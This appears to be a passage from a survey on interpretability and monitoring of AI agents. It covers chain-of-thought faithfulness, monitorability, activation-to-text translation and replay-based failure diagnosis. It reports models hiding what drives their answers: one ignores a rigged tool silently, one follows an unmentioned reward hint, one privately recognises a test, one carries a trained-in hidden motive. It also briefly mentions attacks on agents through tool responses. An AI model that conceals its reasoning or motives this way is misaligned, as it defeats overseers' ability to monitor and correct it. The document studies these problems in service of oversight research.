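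The rates depend heavily on the hint. *Lie to Me* reports that Cornish and Rogers gave DeepSeek-R1 445 logic puzzles and found that it acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A single percentage therefore can't describe how faithful a model is. In another test, three reasoning models were much more faithful than models without reasoning training, but the test covered only hints that appeal to a model's tendency to agree with the user.

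A hint may influence a model before it writes anything. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), Mirtaheri and Belkin used probes to predict, before the first word of reasoning, whether a model would use a hint. These predictions were as good as those of another language model that read the whole chain of thought, and probes applied after the reasoning did better. The early predictions don't prove that the model had already decided, since a probe can detect a tendency that the reasoning might still overturn.

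Some newer work tries to find where in the text the reasoning goes wrong. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, translate the activations at each token of the reasoning into words, layer by layer. They then train a classifier to recognise unfaithful reasoning from how ideas appear, move between layers and reach the output.

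### Why the reasoning is still worth reading

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a 2025 position paper, Korbak and colleagues argue for monitoring these texts despite their gaps. A language model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many calculation steps it can do before writing the next token. On a hard enough task, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back, so a monitor can read them too.

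On this argument, the hint tests show the method at its weakest, because a model can follow a hint without writing anything but may well need to write to plan a long series of actions. The tests still matter because the reason for pursuing a long plan can be as short as a hint.

Arghal and colleagues found the reasoning useful when they hid parts of the maze from the agent. The agent often retraced its path and walked toward known dead ends. Its reasoning dealt almost entirely with the next step and hardly ever with past moves, which suggested why it behaved this way. They saw the same pattern in GPT-5.1-Thinking, a leading model at the time.

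Korbak and colleagues warn that this opportunity is fragile because developers might train models to write reasoning that looks good, or build models that do more of their reasoning in activations. There are already signs that the newest models are harder to monitor. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

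### Agents that write down the future

Developers can also ask an agent to write down its predictions. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Internalizing the Future*, trained agents to write a forecast before each action. The forecast describes the steps ahead, lists a few keywords, and gives as a percentage the agent's confidence that the plan will succeed. This percentage is a written version of the value that MuZero calculates for an action.

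To teach forecasting, the researchers fine-tuned a model with 2 billion weights on examples of good forecasts. Afterward, 99.86% of its outputs followed the format, but its average score on seven sets of search questions was 37.4, compared with 38.2 for a model fine-tuned without forecasts. Two other models, with 3 and 7 billion weights, improved very little.

In one example, a user asked who threw the overalls in Mistress Murphy's chowder. The agent predicted that it would run a search and that the results would answer the question directly. It gave this plan 100% confidence, then immediately wrote that it wasn't getting the right results. The same forecast would fit almost any question. Zhang and colleagues call this the "format-capability gap", because the model learns what a prediction looks like without learning to predict.

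Their remedy has three stages:

1. Before fine-tuning, they train the model on a large collection of recorded tasks. At random points in many of these, another language model, which can see how the task continued, has inserted a forecast.
2. They fine-tune the model to write its own forecasts in a fixed format.
3. They use reinforcement learning to reward correct answers, keywords that match what later happens, and accurate confidence.

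The reward for confidence is I − (q − I)², where q is the stated confidence and I is 1 if the agent succeeds and 0 if it fails. An agent that states 90% confidence receives 0.99 if it succeeds and −0.81 if it fails. At 50%, it receives 0.75 if it succeeds and −0.25 if it fails. An agent maximizes its average reward by stating its true chance of success.

The table shows the average search scores.

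| Training | Without written forecasts | With written forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, then fine-tuning | 38.2 | 37.4 |
| Training on inserted forecasts, then fine-tuning | 39.9 | 41.8 |
| Ordinary training, fine-tuning and standard reinforcement learning | 46.1 | 47.0 |
| Training on inserted forecasts, fine-tuning and standard reinforcement learning | 45.2 | 49.1 |
| The same, but also rewarding the forecasts | – | 50.6 |

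Writing forecasts helped most when the model had first seen many examples of how tasks continue. This supports the researchers' view that a model has to be able to forecast before it adopts the format of writing forecasts.

But the scores don't show that the agent acts on what it predicts. The forecasts made the fine-tuned agent's output on search tasks 18.5% longer, and a model can do more computation when it writes more text, regardless of the content. The keyword reward may also be easy to earn with vague words such as "search" and "answer", and removing it lowered the final score only from 50.6 to 50.1. The evidence that confidence tracks success consists of individual examples.

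These forecasts do have an advantage over the pictures from a Dreamer agent. A standard Dreamer agent never uses the picture to choose its action, but here the forecast is part of the model's input when it chooses. Researchers could therefore replace the forecast and see whether the action changes, just as we changed the 25 minutes to 15.

### Translating activations into text

If an agent doesn't write down its reasons, a tool that translates its activations into text might still recover them. Earlier tools learn from examples with known answers. *LatentQA* trains a language model to answer open-ended questions about another model's activations, and *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) trains models to reproduce explanations generated by other methods. Nobody has such known answers for what a model privately expects or intends.

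*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by checking whether each description can be translated back into the original activation. One copy of the language model, the verbalizer, writes a description of an activation. Another copy, the reconstructor, tries to recover the activation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions.

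If h is the original activation, ĥ the reconstruction and h̄ the average activation, the score is

1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²,

where E is the average over many activations. Always guessing the average would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. The researchers' tools reached 0.6 to 0.8.

A good score doesn't guarantee a true description, because the two copies could develop a private code. The researchers tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

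Another objection is that the verbalizer may mostly guess the text around the activation. The researchers first trained it to summarise that text because it produced nonsense otherwise. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a way to test the objection, using models that other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The user's message is the same for each secret word, so a verbalizer can't find the word by copying the message.

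### What the translations get right and wrong

In one test, Claude Opus 4.6, a large commercial model from Anthropic, had to use a code tool to compute a sum whose answer is 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The translations suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then relied on its own answer. A separate method that traces features through the network supported this account, which the user could not have learned from the model's reply.

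Researchers can also use the translations to change a model's behavior. In another test, the user asked for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took the description of one activation in the prompt, changed "reward" to "penalty", and had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations. When they added the difference to the model's own activation, the model gave odd numbers much more often. Random changes had less effect. The edit contained no instruction about which number to write, so it probably changed how the model represented the reward.

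Similar edits to change a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse" worked only about half the time. The descriptions also contain many false details. For a poem about a rabbit, one description quoted a line about a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the text. Claims about general themes were more often correct than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several tokens were more reliable than those that appeared once. Researchers can check these claims against the text, but they have no equivalent check for claims about what the model intends.

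*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) aims to reduce such inventions. Its translator never receives the investigator's question, so the question's wording can't suggest an answer.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test in which an automated auditor had to find the hidden motive that the company had trained into a model. The auditor succeeded 12–15% of the time with the translations and less than 3% of the time without them.

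The translations also suggested that Opus 4.6 recognised it was being tested in 16% of cases in a destructive-coding test, though it never wrote this down. On real conversations, the figure was below 1%. The contrast is encouraging, but nobody can directly observe what the model believed in any single case. The tools also generate hundreds of tokens for each activation, so Anthropic considers it impractical to translate every token of a long transcript.

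In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that it is more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring methods that inspect activations directly, given the worry about models doing more of their thinking without writing it down.

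## Web and tool-using agents: finding where a long task went wrong

An agent that books flights or issues refunds carries a growing record, including its mistakes, from step to step, whereas the maze agent got a fresh prompt for every move.

A web or tool-using agent works in a loop. It receives an observation, such as the text of a web page, and adds it to its memory, which is often the text in the model's prompt. The model reasons about what to do and calls a tool, for example to click a link or look up an order. The call may change something in the outside world, and its result becomes the next observation.

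### A mistake at step 3 and an error at step 13

For their benchmark, Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, built a simulated back office for an online shop. Agents there handle jobs such as compensating customers for late deliveries, and one of the traps is an outdated compensation policy filed alongside the current one. Suppose an agent falls for it:

1. At steps 1 and 2, the agent reads the customer's complaint and finds their account.
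2. At step 3, it opens the outdated policy, which pays 5% of the order's price. The current one pays 10%.
3. From step 4 to step 12, it looks up the orders and works out which one arrived late.
4. At step 13, it refunds €5 on a €100 order, which is €5 too little.

The refund is correct given the policy in the agent's memory. If the agent writes "the policy pays 5%, so I will refund €5", that is probably a faithful account of step 13, and a heat map would highlight the 5%. But neither the agent's account nor the heat map explains why the agent had the wrong policy.

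*Who Broke the System?* (2026) formally defines the decisive step in a failed task as the earliest step at which replacing the agent's action with the ideal one, then letting the agent continue, makes the task succeed. Correcting the refund at step 13 would make the task succeed, but so would opening the current policy at step 3, so step 3 is decisive. Some tasks need more than one correction, so *FALAT* (2026) looks for the smallest set of steps whose correction would be enough.

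### Three assumptions that fail

The methods that worked on the Sokoban and chess networks may not be able to find step 3. *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Agents*, by Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, argues that these methods depend on three assumptions that often fail for agents.

In a simple test sentence, the cause of a model's choice sits in a few places. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", researchers know that "keys" requires "are", so they can change that word and trace the effect. An agent's prompt may contain a task, a web page, a list of actions and a history, with no indication of which part mattered. Many parts of the network may also each contribute a little.

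Activation patching needs two runs that differ in one known respect. No two steps of an agent's task meet this requirement, because the prompt grows with every action and the page changes.

**The cause of a failure can lie outside the model.** A web agent might do exactly the same computation before and after a website update but succeed only before it, and nothing inside the model would explain the difference.

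Aghzal and colleagues expect failures that develop over a whole trajectory to cause the most trouble. If an agent leaves out a closing bracket when it names a link, that is a surface error anyone can see in the text. Another agent had to find Cristiano Ronaldo's World Cup statistics on ESPN's website. It searched Google for the player and clicked a result, which were both valid actions, but it ended up on Wikipedia instead.

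### Buttons that aren't on the list

Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, tried the standard methods on a web agent. They ran Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about 7 billion weights, on live websites for up to ten steps per task. At each step, a program listed the actions available on the page, and the researchers prompted the model to choose one. They counted an action as hallucinated if it wasn't on the list. In 300 runs, 32.6% of the agent's 2,071 actions were hallucinated.

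In one task, the agent had to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on the site of the car dealer CarMax. It tried to type into a box labelled "Search make, model, or keyword", which wasn't one of the listed options. Clicking "Shop" would have been valid. Many of the other errors were similar. The logit lens showed the model's late layers converging on words such as "Search", "Find" and "Explore", often after passing through the Chinese word for "search". The model seems to have selected a type of button without checking whether the page had one.

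To find the parts responsible, the researchers disturbed the network's components one at a time during valid actions. This could make the agent fail, but the errors differed from the original ones. When they amplified the MLP in layer 15 tenfold, for instance, the model produced strings like "VAR-1000000000" instead of plausible names for missing buttons.

They then tried dozens of combinations of changes to several components. The best one tripled the output of all the attention heads in layer 22 and halved the output of the MLPs in layers 22 to 24. It repaired 8.9% of the hallucinated actions and broke 2.4% of the valid ones. Valid actions are about twice as common as hallucinated ones, so at these rates it would repair about 60 of the agent's actions and break about 33. Including the heads in layer 27 lowered the repair rate to 5.9% and broke 27.6% of the valid actions.

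### Which part of the prompt mattered?

The researchers next applied a form of activation patching to cases where the model had written "Search". They scrambled one part of the text with random noise and measured how likely "Search" remained. Then they restored the original activations at one layer and position at a time to see how much of the probability came back.

| Part scrambled | Probability of "Search" | Largest recovery |
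|---|---|---|
| Start of the code that identifies the button | 0.68 | 0.01 |
| Task description | 0.67 | 0.01 |
| List of actions | 0.33 | 0.36 |

The list of actions clearly influences the choice. The recovery of 0.36 is less informative than it seems, because it came from restoring layer 27, the last of the model's 28 layers, and restoring activations just before the output may do little more than restore the answer. Restoring only the attention output or only the MLP output recovered less than 0.08.

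It is also unclear what about the list leads the model to write "Search". In simpler experiments on factual recall, researchers can replace "Eiffel Tower" with "Colosseum" and see the answer change from Paris to Rome, but they had no comparable replacement to try here.

The source of the agent's information varied from step to step. In about half of the valid steps, the agent had already used the same button earlier in the run, so it could still recover the button's name from its record of past actions when the researchers scrambled the list.

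Each matching pair of runs came from running a step, then rerunning it with the agent's chosen action removed from the list. The agent hallucinated in only 38% of cases. By the next step, the agent chose the same action in the original and altered runs just 28% of the time, and the two runs were often on quite different pages, so activations could no longer sensibly be copied between them.

### Predicting the error without explaining it

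Probes did better. One trained on activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, could often predict a hallucination. It correctly ranked a random hallucinated action against a random valid one about 80% of the time. The probe may partly have detected pages on which the agent tends to go wrong, so, as with the hints in the previous section, this doesn't prove that the model had already decided.

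Aghzal and colleagues also steered the model along the direction a probe had found at the point where the model starts to identify the button. This repaired 85% of the hallucinated actions and broke 7% of the valid ones. These percentages are consistent with a test of only 41 hallucinated actions, and the researchers had tried several layers and strengths. At twice the strength, steering repaired none of the hallucinated actions and broke 97% of the valid ones.

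Steering repaired almost ten times as large a share as changing the components did, but a repair can work without explaining why the agent invented the button. The direction also depended on the prompt's layout. When the actions appeared as a numbered list instead of in JSON, a common data format, the same steering repaired only 58%. Features from a ready-made tool for splitting activations into concepts were no more helpful, since most of those that best separated the two kinds of action had no visible connection to the error.

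These results support the first two of the three objections, at least for one small model. No experiment tested the third, and the newer paper leaves it out. The study also examined a kind of failure that is fairly easy to investigate, because a program can detect a missing button at the step where the agent names it. It did not test harder cases, such as tracing a wrong refund back to a mistake ten steps earlier.

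The researchers propose building benchmarks in which the true cause of each failure is known, training feature-finding tools on agents' own runs, and tracking a model's beliefs from step to step to find when it commits to a plan. All three require a good record of the run.

### Reading the log with another model

Many developers already have such a record and can ask a second language model to read it. *From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with ordinary attribution.

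They started with a task that suits attribution, deciding whether a job advert is for an IT job. When they slightly altered the inputs to a simple word-based classifier, its ranking of the most important words stayed much the same, with an average correlation of 0.86 (1 would mean identical rankings). For a small neural network, the average was 0.61. These figures measure how stable the explanations are, not whether they are correct.

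The agent logs came from 50 customer-service tasks in TAU-bench Airline, where the agent changes bookings through an airline's software, and 33 web research tasks in AssistantBench. GPT-5 read each log and marked whether the agent had broken any of six rules, such as choosing a suitable tool or recovering from errors. It wasn't given the outcome of the task.

The clearest result concerned state tracking, meaning whether the agent kept an accurate picture of the situation as it changed. In the airline tasks, the judge found state-tracking errors in 53% of failed runs and 19% of successful ones, a ratio of 2.7. The percentages correspond to these counts:

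| | State-tracking error | No such error |
|---|---|---|
| Task failed | 10 | 9 |
| Task succeeded | 6 | 25 |

Runs with an error succeeded 37.5% of the time (6 of 16), compared with 73.5% for the others (25 of 34), a relative drop of 49%. These counts add up to 31 successes, but the paper elsewhere gives 28 for the same 50 tasks, so the counts are uncertain. With six rules and so few runs, one rule could also show a gap like this by chance.

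AssistantBench showed no such pattern, but only two of its 33 tasks succeeded. The judge found bad tool choices in 48% of the failures and in neither success, and Chaduvula and colleagues call these mistakes decisive. Even if tool choice had no effect, both successes would be free of such errors about a quarter of the time.

### Why the log can't settle the cause

Losing track of a booking could well make an agent fail, but the two would be correlated even if neither caused the other, because a complicated request gives an agent more chances to lose track and more ways to fail. In the airline results, the judge found incorrect tool use more often in successful runs (45%) than in failed ones (32%). Incorrect tool use probably doesn't help agents succeed, so these figures shouldn't be read causally. Chaduvula and colleagues say that their analysis mainly supports correlational conclusions.

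In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) give an example of the problem from their own work. They studied a collection of attacks on agents and found that in 84.9% of the successful attacks, the harmful instructions reached the agent in a response from an online service. This doesn't show that service responses are especially dangerous, because 84.6% of the labelled tasks delivered the attack that way.

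An AI judge also can't assess anything missing from the log, such as an option the agent had but didn't mention. According to *FALAT*, language models often mistake a later consequence of an error for its cause. In our example, a judge might identify the refund as the cause because the wrong amount appears there. Hiding the final result doesn't fully prevent bias, because the last few steps of a log may make the result obvious.

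Common tests of such judges may not reveal these weaknesses. Existing benchmarks compare the judge's answer with a label from a human or another model. Canale and Soulis cite a finding by Naagarajan and Streif that a judge that always blamed the last step would score 67–96% on these benchmarks.

### What a useful record contains

Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Transparency in Agentic AI*, list what an agent should make visible, including its goals, plans, memory, tool calls, rules and results. For finding the cause of a failure, four things seem particularly important:

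- **The available actions.** Without the list for each page, Aghzal and colleagues couldn't have identified a single hallucinated button. A dispatcher who asks "why not the other action?" also needs to know that the other action was possible.
- **The agent's state at each step.** This includes what was in its memory, and what it had dropped or shortened to save space. The outside world has a state too, such as which refunds the shop has already paid.
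- **Tool calls and their exact results.** A summary that says "found the policy" would hide the fact that it was the wrong one.
- **Versions.** Investigators need to know which model, prompt, tools and documents the agent used, because any of them may have changed since.

Raza and Chaduvula's group propose a Minimal Explanation Packet, which bundles an explanation with the evidence behind it and the results of any checks. In the refund example, the packet could contain a short account of the mistake, the text of both policies, and the result of a rerun with the right policy. The EU's AI Act requires logs for high-risk systems, but Zhu and colleagues report that few deployed systems keep detailed records of their reasoning and intermediate states.

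### Replaying the run with one change

If the record is complete enough, an investigator can return to step 3, open the current policy instead, and let the agent continue. If the refund is now correct, opening the wrong policy affected the outcome. Unlike editing the Sokoban network's plans, this test doesn't require access to the model's internals.

Replay also avoids the problem that made activation patching difficult on the web. The investigator only has to compare how the two runs end, so they can visit completely different pages after the change.

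One rerun isn't enough, since a language model may do better on a second attempt by luck. Canale and Soulis therefore continue each altered run five times. They also restore the same moment, repeat the agent's original action, and continue from there five times. Their score is

causal repair = success rate with the new action − success rate with the original action.

If the task succeeds in four of five runs with the new action and one of five with the original, the score is 80 − 20 = 60 percentage points. The subtraction matters because a task can succeed on a rerun even when nothing has been corrected. When the agent's own action was repeated at a randomly chosen step, the task succeeded 27.7% of the time.

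They used this score to test how well 13 leading models could diagnose failures. The models received the logs of 62 failed runs, averaging 66 steps, and had to name one step and one replacement action for each run. The best, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 points, but none of the differences between the 13 models was statistically reliable. Five of the failures were not repaired by any model.

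### One failed task, four repairs

In one of these runs, an agent spent 44 steps on a customer's late deliveries. It issued the refunds, sent an email at step 43 and declared the task finished. The checker's only complaint was that the email was missing or incomplete. The 13 models proposed different repairs:

| Proposed change | Models | Successes with change | Successes with original action |
|---|---|---|---|
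| Step 43: send a different email | 9 | 4 or 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Step 34: look up a certain order | 2 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Step 34: look up another order | 1 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Step 42: refund a larger amount | 1 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

Replaying the task showed that the larger refund made things worse. A judge reading the log could only have given an opinion, and might have found the refund reasonable.

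Two quite different changes helped, one of them nine steps before the email, so it is hard to single out one cause. A successful repair shows where someone could still have saved the run, which may be long after it went wrong. In our smaller example, paying €10 at step 13 would score just as well as opening the right policy at step 3, because whoever proposes the €10 has already worked out the answer for the agent. Canale and Soulis acknowledge that an effective repair may not be at the earliest cause. To find the decisive step, an investigator would have to test earlier steps too.

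Agreement among models about the cause of a failure is also a poor substitute for testing it. GPT-6 Astra agreed with most other models about which step caused the failure in 87% of cases, the highest rate of any model, but ranked eighth at repairing the failures.

### Changing the history instead of the action

An investigator may suspect that something in the agent's memory, rather than a particular action, caused the failure. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe four ways to test this while keeping the outside world fixed. The investigator can correct an error in the history, insert an error, replace the history with harmless text of the same length, or keep the text but attribute it to someone else.

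The last of these can have a large effect. In a study they cite, Chen and colleagues took wrong claims from models' reasoning and presented the same words as coming from a user, a tool or a memory. The models became 23 to 93 percentage points more likely to correct the claims explicitly. Someone who read only the original logs might have concluded that the models couldn't recognise the mistakes.

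Editing the history can also create a situation that could never occur. If we change the agent's memory after step 13 so that it remembers the right policy, the shop has still paid only €5. To measure the full effect of the mistake, we would have to return to a point before the refund or also correct the shop's records.

Replay takes less work when it reuses the user's later messages. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) changes one of a model's replies in a finished conversation, then gives the model the user's remaining messages as recorded. This isolates the reply's effect on the model, but a real user might have responded differently to the changed reply.

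### When a replay isn't the same run

A replay can go wrong without anyone noticing. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 moments from runs in a simulated environment where tools sometimes failed at random. They used a fixed rule instead of a language model to choose the actions, so any difference had to come from the replay.

In every case, the five copies restored from the same moment behaved identically to one another. But they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of the 24 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved state had left out the position in the computer's sequence of random numbers, so tools failed at different points than in the original run. Saving that position too removed every difference.

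Comparing copies with each other would not have revealed the fault, and neither would checking the final result, which was the same in all 24 cases. Pakhomov and Nijkamp therefore want researchers to measure and report how closely an unaltered replay matches the original run. None of the replay methods they reviewed did so. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026), which measures how resampling one step shifts the range of outcomes, had validated its estimates only on artificial examples with known answers.

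Canale and Soulis check that each observation matches the original exactly before they change anything. They can do this because nothing in their simulated shop happens by chance. Real websites change without notice, and a company that hosts a model may not offer exactly repeatable output, so researchers there have to compare many runs with and without the change they are testing. They also can't repeatedly send a real customer the same email, so they need a copy of the agent's environment to experiment in.

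### Logs or internals?

I expect the log and a replay to provide most of the explanation for the refund failure, and the same holds for most failures that begin with something the agent read or did. An investigator can use them to identify step 3 and confirm that it mattered. Combining explanations of separate components doesn't achieve this. As Zhu and colleagues point out, a heat map scores pixels, attention weights score words and a log lists actions, with no common scale for deciding which one reveals the fault.

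Neither method shows why the agent preferred the outdated policy. Further replays could narrow down the reason, for example by swapping the order of the search results or removing the date from one document. These replays change the model's inputs without examining its internals, which is often enough. In a 2026 evaluation, Anthropic asked AI agents to predict how edits to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Agents with tools for reading the model's activations predicted no better than agents that had only the transcript.

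That result covers behaviour that an edit to the prompt can change, and the tools may improve. Examining a model's internals is more useful when the transcript leaves out the reason for its behaviour. When Claude Opus 4.6 ignored its rigged code tool, a log would have shown the conflict but not the reason for it, which the translated activations suggested.

Internals may also help before an action, when there is no outcome to compare. Canale and Soulis had some of the models monitor the same failing runs step by step, with one chance to replace an action that the agent couldn't undo. GPT-6.1 Sol raised the success rate by 45.2 points when it diagnosed the finished runs, but by only 30.6 points when it intervened live. It often intervened early and made the agent look something up, so the agent could still repeat its mistake later.

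A probe like the one in the web study could warn a supervisor that the next action is likely to be wrong, if it still works when the prompt's format changes. The supervisor would still have to find the right action. *When Does Correction Become Repair?* (2026) points out that a warning alone doesn't show whether the agent should use a different tool, change the details of the tool call or make no call.
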